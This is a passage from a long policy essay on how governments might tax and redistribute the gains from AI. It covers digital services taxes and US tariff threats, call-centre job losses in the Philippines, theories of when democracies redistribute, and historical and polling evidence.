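A country that only buys AI lost less from this than the headlines suggest. The third step shares the money according to where a company has staff and buildings, so a country where it has only customers would have received nothing. The minimum tax also adds nothing to the tax on profits already taxed at 15%, as those of large multinationals are in Ireland. Critics cited by Regfollower say the momentum on tax reform has moved to the United Nations. Governments there are negotiating a convention that would include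 rules for taxing services sold across borders, but the United States left the talks in 2025.

**Consumption taxes.** Most countries with a VAT already charge it on digital services that households buy from abroad. The Philippines began doing so in 2025, at 12%. A business can normally reclaim the VAT on the AI services it buys, but its customers pay VAT on whatever it sells them. The tax applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, so it is harder to portray as discrimination against foreign firms. But it raises money only from what residents spend, and if 13% of output left the country in AI fees, they would have that much less to spend.

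### The threat of tariffs

On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said it would override existing trade agreements (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The EU had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before, and Brussels held its position (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In April Trump had threatened Britain with "a big tariff" over its digital services tax (Lacey 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*).

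Trump probably could not act as quickly as he said. The Supreme Court struck down his main emergency tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). A slower route is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs after an investigation into unfair practices. The US government used it against digital services taxes between 2019 and 2021, settling on tariffs of 25% and then suspending them. The US trade representative's office used it again in November, making findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

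Several governments have given way under this kind of pressure. Wossnig notes that Canada repealed its digital tax, India dropped its levy and Italy agreed to reform its own. Britain sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, so it is risking a lot for a tax that raises £800 million. The risk would be easier to justify if the tax raised £110 billion, and Wossnig expects the case for accepting retaliation to grow stronger as AI takes over more work.

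Competition would reduce the fee without provoking tariffs. Chinese developers already release strong models that anyone can download, and if these drove the price of AI down to its cost, the foreign owner would have no excess profit to take abroad. Wossnig's warning that this would leave nothing to tax seems too pessimistic, because the 13% of output would stay with British firms and workers. If they paid 30% tax on it, the state would collect about 4% of output, roughly what the levy raises.

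### Call centres in middle-income countries

These taxes would do little for a country whose workers serve customers abroad. Suppose an American phone company cancels its contract with a call centre in Manila and buys a chatbot from an American AI company. The sale, the saving and the profit are all in the United States. The Philippines loses wages, tax revenue and export earnings, and it has no payment to tax.

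Call-centre work is already shrinking worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall in any quarter from 2009 until then. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

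Few people who leave call centres in these countries move into the better jobs that are still growing. Of those who move to another job, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The timing is consistent with AI as a cause but does not prove it.

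The Philippines does not fit this pattern yet. Its call centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion.

Differences in cost could explain why both sets of figures are right. Suppose, using invented prices, that an hour of phone support costs $30 from an agent in Ohio and $12 from one in Manila. If AI can do the work for $20, it displaces the agent in Ohio but not the one in Manila, and some companies may move work to Manila instead of buying AI. If the price of AI then falls to $8, the agent in Manila is at risk too. Employment in the Philippines could therefore grow for some years and then fall quickly.

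In 2022 the industry's trade association aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it cut that target to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, blaming AI and global competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). In the worse case, revenue would be about 8% higher than in 2025, with 3% fewer workers. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the *Straits Times* column, points out that the old target required growth of almost 10% a year, so part of the cut corrects earlier optimism.

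Employment figures may also miss some of the damage. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without dismissing them. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that former employees allege the outsourcing company TTEC put at least 1,500 people on this status after an American client ended its contract.

AI could still help the industry. In one study cited by Punongbayan, AI assistance raised the number of customer problems that support staff solved per hour by 15%, and less experienced workers gained most. Cheaper service might win the Philippines more clients. But American politicians are trying to bring call-centre jobs home, through a bipartisan bill and proposals from the communications regulator. That gives the Philippine government another reason not to provoke the United States over taxes.

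### Where there is little safety net

A Filipino worker who loses a job can claim about half pay, up to a cap, for at most two months. The law also makes employers pay at least a month's wages for each year of service when they replace staff with labour-saving technology. That is generous to long-serving workers, but the firm that has to pay may have just lost its main client.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimates in its *World Social Protection Report 2024-26* that 16.7% of unemployed people worldwide receive a cash unemployment benefit. In the poorest countries hardly anyone does. More than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, so they have no contributions on which to base a claim, and people who cannot afford to be unemployed take whatever work they can find. Job losses there would push more people into street trades and farming and lower earnings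 in that work, while the unemployment rate might barely change.

Poor countries have fewer jobs that AI can do. But according to an ILO working paper cited by Revelio Labs, the most exposed jobs there are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady work.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warn that new technology could, in the longer term, reverse the gains poor countries have made from trade. Over the past half century, many of these countries grew by selling their plentiful low-paid labour to richer ones, first in factories and later in offices. If machines do that work more cheaply, those countries lose their main advantage. Technology that saves raw materials would also hurt commodity exporters, and markets in which one firm takes most of the sales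 would favour the rich countries where such firms are based.

The earlier argument that everyone could gain if a government compensated the losers assumes that winners and losers live under the same government. Among groups of countries, the European Union comes closest to meeting that condition. Coakley (2026), in *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition*, proposes setting aside part of the EU's 2028-2034 budget for workers whose jobs AI changes or removes. Ireland could then tax an AI company's European profits while the common budget helped clerks in Spain, although the EU would still have to raise the money from its members. The United States and the Philippines have no comparable shared budget. Of the schemes for sharing AI profits, O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall pledge could pay people in any country, if AI companies signed it.

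## Why might political systems share the gains, and why might they not?

Almost every way of sharing the gains from AI requires a government willing to adopt it. The United States is well placed to share them, because it hosts many of the companies that other countries would struggle to tax. But a country that can afford to help displaced workers may still choose not to. Economists and political scientists have several theories of when governments redistribute, and these lead to different predictions about how governments would respond to a large fall in labour demand.

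### What would voters want?

The simplest reason to expect a democracy to share the gains is that most people would benefit. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) models this idea. In the model, the state taxes all earnings at one rate and pays everyone the same sum, and voters choose the rate by majority. People with lower incomes want a higher rate, so the result depends on the voter with the median income.

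Suppose three voters earn 20, 50 and 110, an average of 60. A 30% tax raises 54, which is shared equally, so each voter receives 18. The middle voter pays 15 in tax and so gains 3, and the poorest gains 12, so together they outvote the richest. Now suppose AI raises the richest voter's income to 170 and leaves the others unchanged. The average rises to 80, the same tax gives each voter 24, and the middle voter's gain triples to 9.

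Voters stop short of taxing everything away because people earn less when taxes are high, which shrinks the payment. In a simplified version of Meltzer and Richard's formula, the middle voter's preferred tax rate is

*(m − 1) ÷ (m − 1 + m × ε)*

Here m is average income divided by the middle voter's income, and ε is the percentage by which incomes fall when people keep 1% less of what they earn. The table uses an ε of 0.5, as in the earlier example of wage taxes, and a much higher value for income that easily escapes tax.

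| Average income ÷ middle voter's income | Preferred tax rate, ε = 0.5 | Preferred tax rate, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 (first example) | 25% | 8% |
| 1.6 (after AI) | 43% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Middle voter has no income | 67% | 33% |

The predicted tax is higher when average income is further above the median. *Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) points out that empirical tests often reject this prediction.

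In this model, job losses alone would hardly change the vote, while a rise in average income would matter far more. If 5% of voters lost their whole income, and all of them came from the better-paid half, the new middle voter would be someone who used to rank 45th from the bottom out of 100 instead of 50th. In the earlier example, where output grew from 100 to 150 and wages stood still, m would rise from 1.2 to about 1.8, and the middle voter's preferred tax would rise from 25% to 47%. The model therefore gives much more reason to expect voters to share in an AI boom than to expect them to support displaced workers if AI cuts jobs without making the country much richer.

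Meltzer and Richard also left capital out of their model. They noted that pensioners with a lot of property would support benefits funded by taxes on wages but oppose taxes on property. That would be a serious obstacle to sharing the gains in an ageing country where wages were shrinking. But voters may tax capital lightly today because investment raises their own pay. In a version of the model with economic growth, Strulik finds that the incentive to redistribute rises when capital accumulation raises productivity less. If new machines stopped raising wages, workers would lose that reason to tax the machines' owners lightly.

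People also vote for benefits as insurance against losing their own income. A programmer earning $130,000 would lose money if the state taxed everyone to make equal payments, but might still want insurance against unemployment. If the chance of a year out of work is 5%, cover for half the salary costs about $3,250 a year. If AI puts well-paid people's jobs at risk, they could come to support benefits that few of them needed before.

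This motive has limits. Moene and Wallerstein argued in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* (2001) that people want more insurance as they become richer, so a middle voter whose pay had fallen behind might want less of it. People must also believe that they are at risk themselves. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce over twenty years, but only 28% expected an impact on their own job. AI has improved a lot since then, so more people may now feel at risk.

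Finally, higher output makes any given transfer cheaper. In the boom with stagnant wages, a transfer of 18 from the richest tenth to everyone else would restore the old shares of income, and the richest tenth would still have 81, 50% more than before. Voters could even start sharing the gains before the boom arrived. Meltzer and Richard suggested that a voter has as much reason to tax the future rich as the present rich, and a government can tax the future rich by borrowing.

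### What could stop them?

Money can outweigh votes when a few people have a lot at stake. Under the Sanders bill, each American stood to gain about $1,020 a year on the most hopeful estimate, while OpenAI's shareholders would have lost stock worth about $426 billion. Spending $1 billion to defeat the bill would cost them less than a quarter of 1% of that. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

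Companies can use their money to fund candidates, lobby, hire former officials and persuade the public. They also have influence without doing any of this, because a government that wants jobs and growth needs them to invest. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI has given technology companies more reason to shape their own regulation, because they have put so much capital into data centres and other fixed assets.

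In Meltzer and Richard's model, organised money moves the decisive voter up the income scale. About two-thirds of American households have below-average incomes. If money shifted the decisive vote from the middle household to the one two-thirds of the way up, the preferred tax rate would drop to roughly zero.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a loop in which inequality increases elite influence, corruption and populism, and the weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality. They think a large shock, such as AI displacing many workers, could speed up this loop. Most voters would then have more to gain from redistribution but less power to get it, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect would be larger.

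People with below-average incomes can rationally oppose redistribution if they expect to earn more than the average later, as Bénabou and Ok showed in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (2001). Suppose a redistributive tax will stay in force for years, and three voters who earn 20, 50 and 110 today expect to earn 40, 62 and 78 in future. The average stays at 60, but the middle voter expects to earn more than that and votes against the tax. This reasoning holds only if voters are not too averse to risk. A lasting fall in labour demand should weaken such hopes, because most people expect to rise through work. In Trammell and Patel's automated economy, a person's position would depend mostly on inheritance.

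**Distrust.** The middle voter who pays 15 to receive 18 stops gaining once waste and fraud take a sixth of the money. Fraud alone took 11% to 15% of pandemic unemployment benefits. Once the richest voter's income rises to 170, that limit rises to three-eighths, so a larger boom makes a badly run programme easier to support. Trust would still matter during the transition, when the boom might not have reached most people. Coakley argues that democratic stability depends less on employment figures than on whether citizens think their government is managing the change fairly and competently.

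Workers may also disagree with each other. If eight million lost their jobs, about 150 million would keep theirs and pay for the benefits, and AI would make some of those still employed better off. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) summarises a model by Roy and Saha in which workers with different skills vote on both automation and redistribution. Depending on how productive the machines are and how skills are spread, voters choose either full automation with redistribution or moderate automation with none. In a later version, displaced workers move into another sector and push down wages there, so the workers already in it come to dislike automation too. By that reasoning, if displaced programmers took jobs in shops, the other shop workers would also come to dislike automation.

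**Capital that can move.** If owners can shift income abroad, a given tax raises less, which is what a higher ε means. In the table, raising ε from 0.5 to 2 cuts the middle voter's preferred tax after AI from 43% to 16%. The voter wants redistribution just as much but knows that a higher tax would drive money abroad. AI capital is only partly mobile, since a company cannot move a finished data centre but can build the next one elsewhere and book its profits in Ireland.

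### Did workers win a share because others needed them?

These theories assume that a majority can get its way if it agrees on something. An older line of thought concerns why the rich ever let the majority vote on their property. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that nineteenth-century elites did so because they feared revolution. Workers could threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump, and everyone knew that elites could break a promise to share their income once the danger had passed. Giving workers the vote made the promise believable because it gave them lasting power over taxes. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) extends this reasoning to constitutional social rights and describes the welfare state as "a commitment technology".

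The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi put more weight on workers' organisation than on revolt. According to his power resources theory, owners draw power from their capital, which a few people can use alone. Workers have only their numbers and their labour, which give them power when they act together through unions and parties. If he is right, welfare states should be largest where unions and left-wing parties have been strong, as in Sweden.

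Automation threatens the half of that power that comes from labour. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 a day and an AI system could do the same work for $110. A strike by the clerk would then cost the firm at most $10 a day, because it could use the AI instead. Having that option weakens the clerk's position even if the firm never replaces anyone. Workers would keep their numbers, and therefore their votes. The dispute over AI is largely about whether votes alone would be enough to secure them a share of the gains.

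Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think political systems often would not share the gains from automation. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* compares advanced AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people generate taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. A government funded by oil has less need for educated workers, and the same would be true of one funded by AI profits. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have little financial reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI does not run out and could also replace soldiers and officials.

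They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The United States would still get about 65% of its federal revenue from wages after a ten-point fall in the labour share, under the earlier assumptions of a 22% tax on wages and an 11% tax on extra capital income. Wages would supply less than half only if the labour share fell from 57% to about a third.

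Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond taxes. Citizens control a state through elections, but also because it depends on them to run offices, obey laws voluntarily and serve in the police and army. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could take over much of this work, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue but matter less. Companies that profited from automation could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

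In their milder outcome, people live comfortably on capital income or a UBI but no longer decide much. Those who depend on transfers would then have little power to protect those payments. Carvalho describes a harsher worst case, which he presents as a tail risk. If elites no longer needed workers, he argues, they would have no reason to support a UBI and some reason to undo reforms such as public education.

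Acemoglu and colleagues work through this conflict in a formal model. The state serves only the owners of capital, workers revolt if they expect enough others to join, and a successful revolt takes the owners' capital. The chance that the regime survives is

*(labour share ÷ capital share) ÷ β*

where β measures how much rebels gain from success, relative to the income from capital. If β is 2, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving when labour receives 60% of income, and a 33% chance when it receives 40%. Individual firms ignore this risk, so they automate more than owners as a group would like.

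Owners can reduce the danger of revolt by limiting automation, by paying for public services that workers would lose if they revolted, or by repression. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation widens the gap, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Owners in a rich, highly automated economy therefore choose repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak enough for cheap services to contain it. This holds even when firms can also create new tasks for workers.

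In a democracy, workers in the model vote for the highest tax they can collect, and owners support a coup if that tax is too high. In a very capital-rich economy, the limit is

*1 − (chance that repression works × share of output left after paying for it)*

If repression works 95% of the time and costs 20% of output, owners prefer a coup to any tax above 24%. If repression costs 65% of output, as in one of the paper's illustrations, that threshold rises to 67%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the cost of repression, which Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI surveillance to reduce. Mobile capital limits how much tax a democracy can collect, but it also gives owners less reason to overthrow the democracy.

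The model accounts better for why owners might want repression than for how they would get it. Its owners act as one group and can change the regime if they are willing to pay, whereas real governments include courts, parties, generals and officials with their own aims. Similar conflicts have ended differently in different countries. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners when the miners feared displacement, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

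Others doubt that people would lose political power along with their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who noticed they were losing influence might interrupt that progress, although Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between firms and between countries makes this difficult.

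### Pensioners, oil states and Norway

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep a large share of national income without working for it. They can't strike, are unlikely to revolt, and many pay little tax, yet American politicians rarely dare to cut Social Security. But pensioners do vote, and about three-quarters of Americans over 65 did so in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. That younger group is the nearest in age to the young workers whose employment has fallen behind in AI-exposed jobs.

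But pensioners have advantages that displaced workers lack. Almost everyone expects to grow old, so younger voters who support pensions are protecting their own future income as well as their parents'. Pensioners also paid in for decades, which makes the benefit look earned. Some of pensioners' income did depend on workers' power. Unions bargained for employer pensions, and many non-union firms offered similar ones to keep unions out, according to Logos' *The End of Retirement*. Employers have since replaced many of these with individual savings accounts, while Social Security, which depends on votes, has lasted better. That is encouraging for a UBI, which everyone would receive, but less so for benefits that go only to people displaced by AI.

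Some oil states also pay generous benefits, although their governments hardly need their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, overlooks this when it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 (Eibl and Hertog, *From Rents to Welfare*, 2023). Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person and also had a single ruler from the 1970s, but its rate was still 109 in 2010.

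Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers were fighting an organised movement that wanted to take over the central government, and they used welfare to win away its supporters. In Eibl and Hertog's worldwide comparison, secondary school enrolment over the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher in oil states facing such a movement than in oil states without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, because rulers can't easily buy off people who want their own country. Brief protests don't normally lead to lasting programmes either, though they can produce quick payments. Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending during the Arab uprisings of 2011.

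The oil states are therefore weak evidence against Drago and Laine's argument, because their rulers shared the money when they felt threatened. Drago and Laine expect AI-equipped governments to detect such movements early and have drones that could defeat an uprising. They also think rulers who bought off their people could return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog give some reason to doubt this last point, because cutting an established programme gives opponents something to rally around. Oman's welfare state has outlasted the rebellion by about half a century.

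Their findings also differ from Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which a stronger threat pushes the state towards repression. This is probably because of who holds the money. An oil ruler can pay for schools and soldiers from the same public income without taxing any powerful group, whereas the state in the model has to tax the owners it serves. If so, a government that already received a large share of AI profits before a crisis would find it much easier to buy peace than one that had to take the money from private owners first.

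Norway has shared its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* stresses that the country had a well-functioning democracy long before it found oil. Its officials were competent and rarely corrupt, and its press examined what they did. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. By this standard, the United States and western Europe start from a better position than most oil states did, unless Bell and Korinek's loop weakens their democracies first.

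Norway is only a partial test, however, because oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, so the state still needs workers and their taxes. Norway also owned its oil from the start, while private investors own the AI companies. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of Norwegian resource policy, concludes that the country's continued reliance on oil and gas makes it hard to say whether it has escaped the curse. No country has yet shown that a democracy can keep sharing its income after most of its people have stopped producing it.

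### Why timing matters

Rules for sharing the gains from automation may be easier to pass while nobody knows who will lose from it. Suppose 100 workers each earn $100,000 and have a 5% chance of a year without work. Insurance for half their pay costs each of them $2,500, and most might accept. Now suppose it becomes clear that 50 of them face a 10% chance and the others none. The safe half would be paying $2,500 for nothing, and if they dropped out, the rest would have to pay $5,000 each. Forecasts of which occupations AI will affect still differ widely, as *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* reports, so many workers don't yet know which group they are in.

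Owners also have less to lose if they agree to share the gains early. O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall pledge costs a company almost nothing until its profits are enormous, whereas a tax on existing fortunes creates opponents who can afford to fight it. Workers could also bargain now, while employers still need them. *Position* argues for passing token taxes before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, questions whether democratic institutions could cope with annual growth of 30% and double-digit unemployment.

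The median-voter model suggests that demand for redistribution comes late, because voters gain more from it after incomes have diverged. Emergencies also make governments act quickly, as Congress did in March 2020. But politicians need not wait for mass unemployment. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, argues that workers lose economic power well before they claim a benefit, for example when an algorithm monitors them or when their employer can compare the cost of employing them with the cost of a machine. Parties could organise around those grievances while most of the people affected still had jobs.

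Legislators could also pass rules now that take effect only if jobs or wages fall, as the Casar and Wyden bills would do with their unemployment triggers. Opponents would have less to object to today, and in a crisis the rules would take effect unless Congress voted to repeal them, so it would not have to agree on new ones. Congress could still repeal the rules if they were not in the constitution. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its fund, but only ordinary law protects the dividend, and legislators have cut it.

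## What does the record show about redistribution in practice?

Researchers have tested these theories against two centuries of tax laws, thousands of opinion polls and the votes of people whose jobs were threatened by automation. The simplest theory, that voters tax the rich more as income inequality rises, fits this evidence poorly.

### When governments taxed the rich

*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) examines tax rates in 20 countries going back to 1800. It finds that governments did not generally tax the rich more when inequality was high, and that giving poorer people the vote made little difference. The big increases came with the two world wars, in countries that put at least 2% of their population in uniform. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and Britain's from about 8% to over 50%. Rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the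 fighting.

Scheve and Stasavage explain this by arguing that people see very high taxes on the rich as fair when they believe the state has already treated citizens unequally and the tax makes up for it. Governments had conscripted young men while factory owners earned war profits, so campaigners demanded the "conscription of wealth". When mass armies disappeared, the argument lost its force and top rates came down.

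American history only partly fits this pattern. Congress raised the top income tax rate from 25% to 63% in 1932 and to 79% by 1936, all in peacetime. Mass unemployment may therefore have some of the same effect on tax rates as war, although the Depression is a single case.

Displaced workers could make a similar claim of unequal sacrifice, since AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without paying for it, and the tax code favours machines over wages. But the pandemic gives some reason to doubt that the claim would succeed. Nurses and shop workers took risks that office staff avoided, yet Congress did not raise the top income tax rate.

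Since 1980, taxes on the rich have fallen as inequality has grown. The International Monetary Fund calculated in its *Fiscal Monitor* (2017) that the average top income tax rate in OECD countries dropped from 62% in 1981 to 35% in 2015. But public social spending rose from about 15% of output in 1980 to about 20% before the pandemic, mostly because of pensions and health care.

Kenworthy and Pontusson (2005), in *Rising Inequality and the Politics of Redistribution in Affluent Countries*, found that most welfare states offset more inequality in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly because more people qualified for existing programmes. Causa and Hermansen (2017), in an OECD study of working-age households, found that redistribution then weakened in most countries from the mid-1990s, largely because cash benefits, especially social insurance, replaced less of people's lost income. Welfare states have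 therefore responded to shocks mostly through existing rules, which governments have since made less generous to the people AI might displace.

### Whose wishes become policy?

The best-known American evidence on whose views shape policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. For each proposal they estimated the views of someone with a middle income and of someone richer than 90% of the population, and added the positions of major interest groups.

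Gilens and Page found that the US government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that only one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Once they held the views of affluent people and interest groups constant, the views of people with middle incomes made almost no difference. They also found that changes supported by 80% of the public succeeded only about 43% of the time, because American institutions make it easy to block new laws. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on polls about AI.

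Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, point out that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals. On the 185 where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the affluent side won 53% of the time and the middle 47%. When two groups agree so often, a statistical model can easily credit one group with outcomes that both wanted. Bashir (2015) adds that Gilens and Page's model explains little of the variation in which proposals succeed.

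Elkjær and Iversen (2020), in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, compared taxes and transfers in rich democracies over about half a century, looking at who received money rather than whose opinions prevailed. They found that the middle class had held its share, receiving more as the rich became richer. The middle class did well whether left- or right-wing parties governed, while poorer households did better under the left.

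This result is reassuring about democracy in general, but less so about displaced workers. Much of what the middle class receives is pensions, schooling and health care, which a government can protect while it cuts unemployment insurance. A middle class that keeps its share might vote against a programme for, say, the 5% of workers who lost their jobs. If AI displaced enough people to reach the middle of the income scale, the interests of displaced workers would be closer to those of the middle class, which has usually been able to defend itself.

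### How people vote when machines threaten their jobs

Studies suggest that workers threatened by robots often turn to parties that offer something other than redistribution. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

A person's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to robots, because robots may already have pushed them out of a factory and into a shop. The study therefore used age, sex, education and region to predict which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread. It combined this with how easily machines could do the work in those occupations and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for their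 views on immigration and other known causes of such support.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the 2016 presidential election, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before it. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes was enough to change the result, and many other things could have caused one.

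Yet people in threatened jobs do tend to want redistribution. Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. People whose occupations involved more routine work were more likely to say that the government should reduce income differences. The link was stronger among those with higher incomes, who had more to lose, which supports the idea that people want benefits as insurance.

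The two findings are compatible because voters choose between parties, not between separate policies. A worker exposed to automation who wants better benefits may also want less immigration, and vote on that basis. The parties that gain votes from automation may therefore not be the ones most willing to tax its profits.

Better unemployment benefits may weaken the link between job loss and support for the far right. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou (2019), in *Does unemployment matter?*, found that higher unemployment went with more support for far-right parties only in countries where benefits replaced little of the old wage. Other differences between countries could explain this pattern, but if benefits do explain it, a weak safety net would make it harder to build a majority for a stronger one.

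### Does knowing about automation change what people want?

Surveys like Thewissen and Rueda's cannot show that the threat of automation causes a person's opinions, because people in routine jobs differ from others in many ways. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving information to randomly chosen respondents.

*No Rage Against the Machines* (Baobao Zhang, 2019) reports three experiments with American workers. Those who read about the present and future effects of automation became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. A British experiment, *Automation and the future of work* (Jeffrey, 2021), found that the way politicians frame automation matters more. Support for redistribution rose when people read that a few would gain from automation at the expense of many.

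People who want the government to act may also prefer other measures to compensation. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed Spanish workers and found little evidence that vulnerable or worried workers wanted more compensation. These workers wanted the government to slow the technology down. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) told Americans about layoffs with different causes. Support for government action rose whatever the cause, but respondents favoured limits on imports over payments to the workers, especially when the jobs had gone abroad.

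Unlike reading about a future threat, losing a job does change people's views on welfare. *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (Margalit, 2013) followed the same Americans for four years, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. People who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending. The change was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, and it faded as people found work again. A temporary shock would therefore leave little lasting support, but people who never found comparable work might keep their new views. That is a reason to expect more demand for help if job losses are permanent, but only after people have lost their jobs.

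### A cash benefit that worked and lapsed

The expanded child tax credit of 2021 shows that good results can do little to protect a new programme. Congress raised the yearly credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and let families with little or no income claim the full amount for the first time. From July to December the government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments of up to $300 a child, reaching more than 35 million families.

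Child poverty under the Census Bureau's supplemental measure was 9.7% in 2020, 5.2% in 2021 and 12.4% in 2022, after the child tax credit expansion had expired. Other pandemic aid also helped lower the rate in 2021, and the end of that aid helped raise it in 2022, but the Bureau estimated that the credit alone kept 2.9 million children out of poverty in 2021.

The House voted to extend the payments. The Senate was split 50-50 and every Republican opposed the extension, so the payments ended when one Democrat, Joe Manchin, refused to support it. The Democratic Party failed to enact Build Back Better, the wider plan that included the payments, "amid a fight among its own ranks" (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Manchin wanted a work requirement, and polls found voters divided over making the credit permanent.

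Six monthly payments of the expanded child tax credit in 2021 probably gave parents too little time to come to rely on the money and organise to defend it. Alaska's legislators have cut their state's dividend but have not dared to abolish it in more than forty years. The expanded credit also had an expiry date, so opponents could end it without passing a law. In 2025 Congress made a smaller credit of $2,200 permanent, but left the poorest families unable to claim all of it. For an AI shock, this record suggests that a benefit with no end date would be safer than a more generous one that Congress has to renew.

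### What Americans say about sharing AI's gains

Polls in 2026 found strong support for sharing the gains from AI. Blake reports that nearly 80% of Americans in an October AP-NORC poll called protecting workers extremely or very important. In July, 69% of 1,690 adults supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund, the main provision of the Sanders bill, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc cautions that the wording of such questions affects the answers, and few respondents can have thought much about an unfamiliar idea.

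CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a harder test. CSAIP, which develops policies for spreading AI's gains, worked with Blue Rose Research, the Democratic firm whose poll prompted Bruenig's essay. The survey covered 79 policies. Respondents read one short argument for each policy and one against it, then had to choose a side. Even so, 61 policies had more supporters than opponents, and the top dozen led by at least 40 percentage points.

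Job and training policies polled clearly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. This matches Blue Rose's earlier poll, in which Americans preferred jobs to income support. CSAIP admits that some of the policies large enough for the problem "face an uphill battle" with the public. The 69% support for a wealth fund also looks fragile, because AI companies would campaign against it with much more than one sentence.

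### California's billionaire tax

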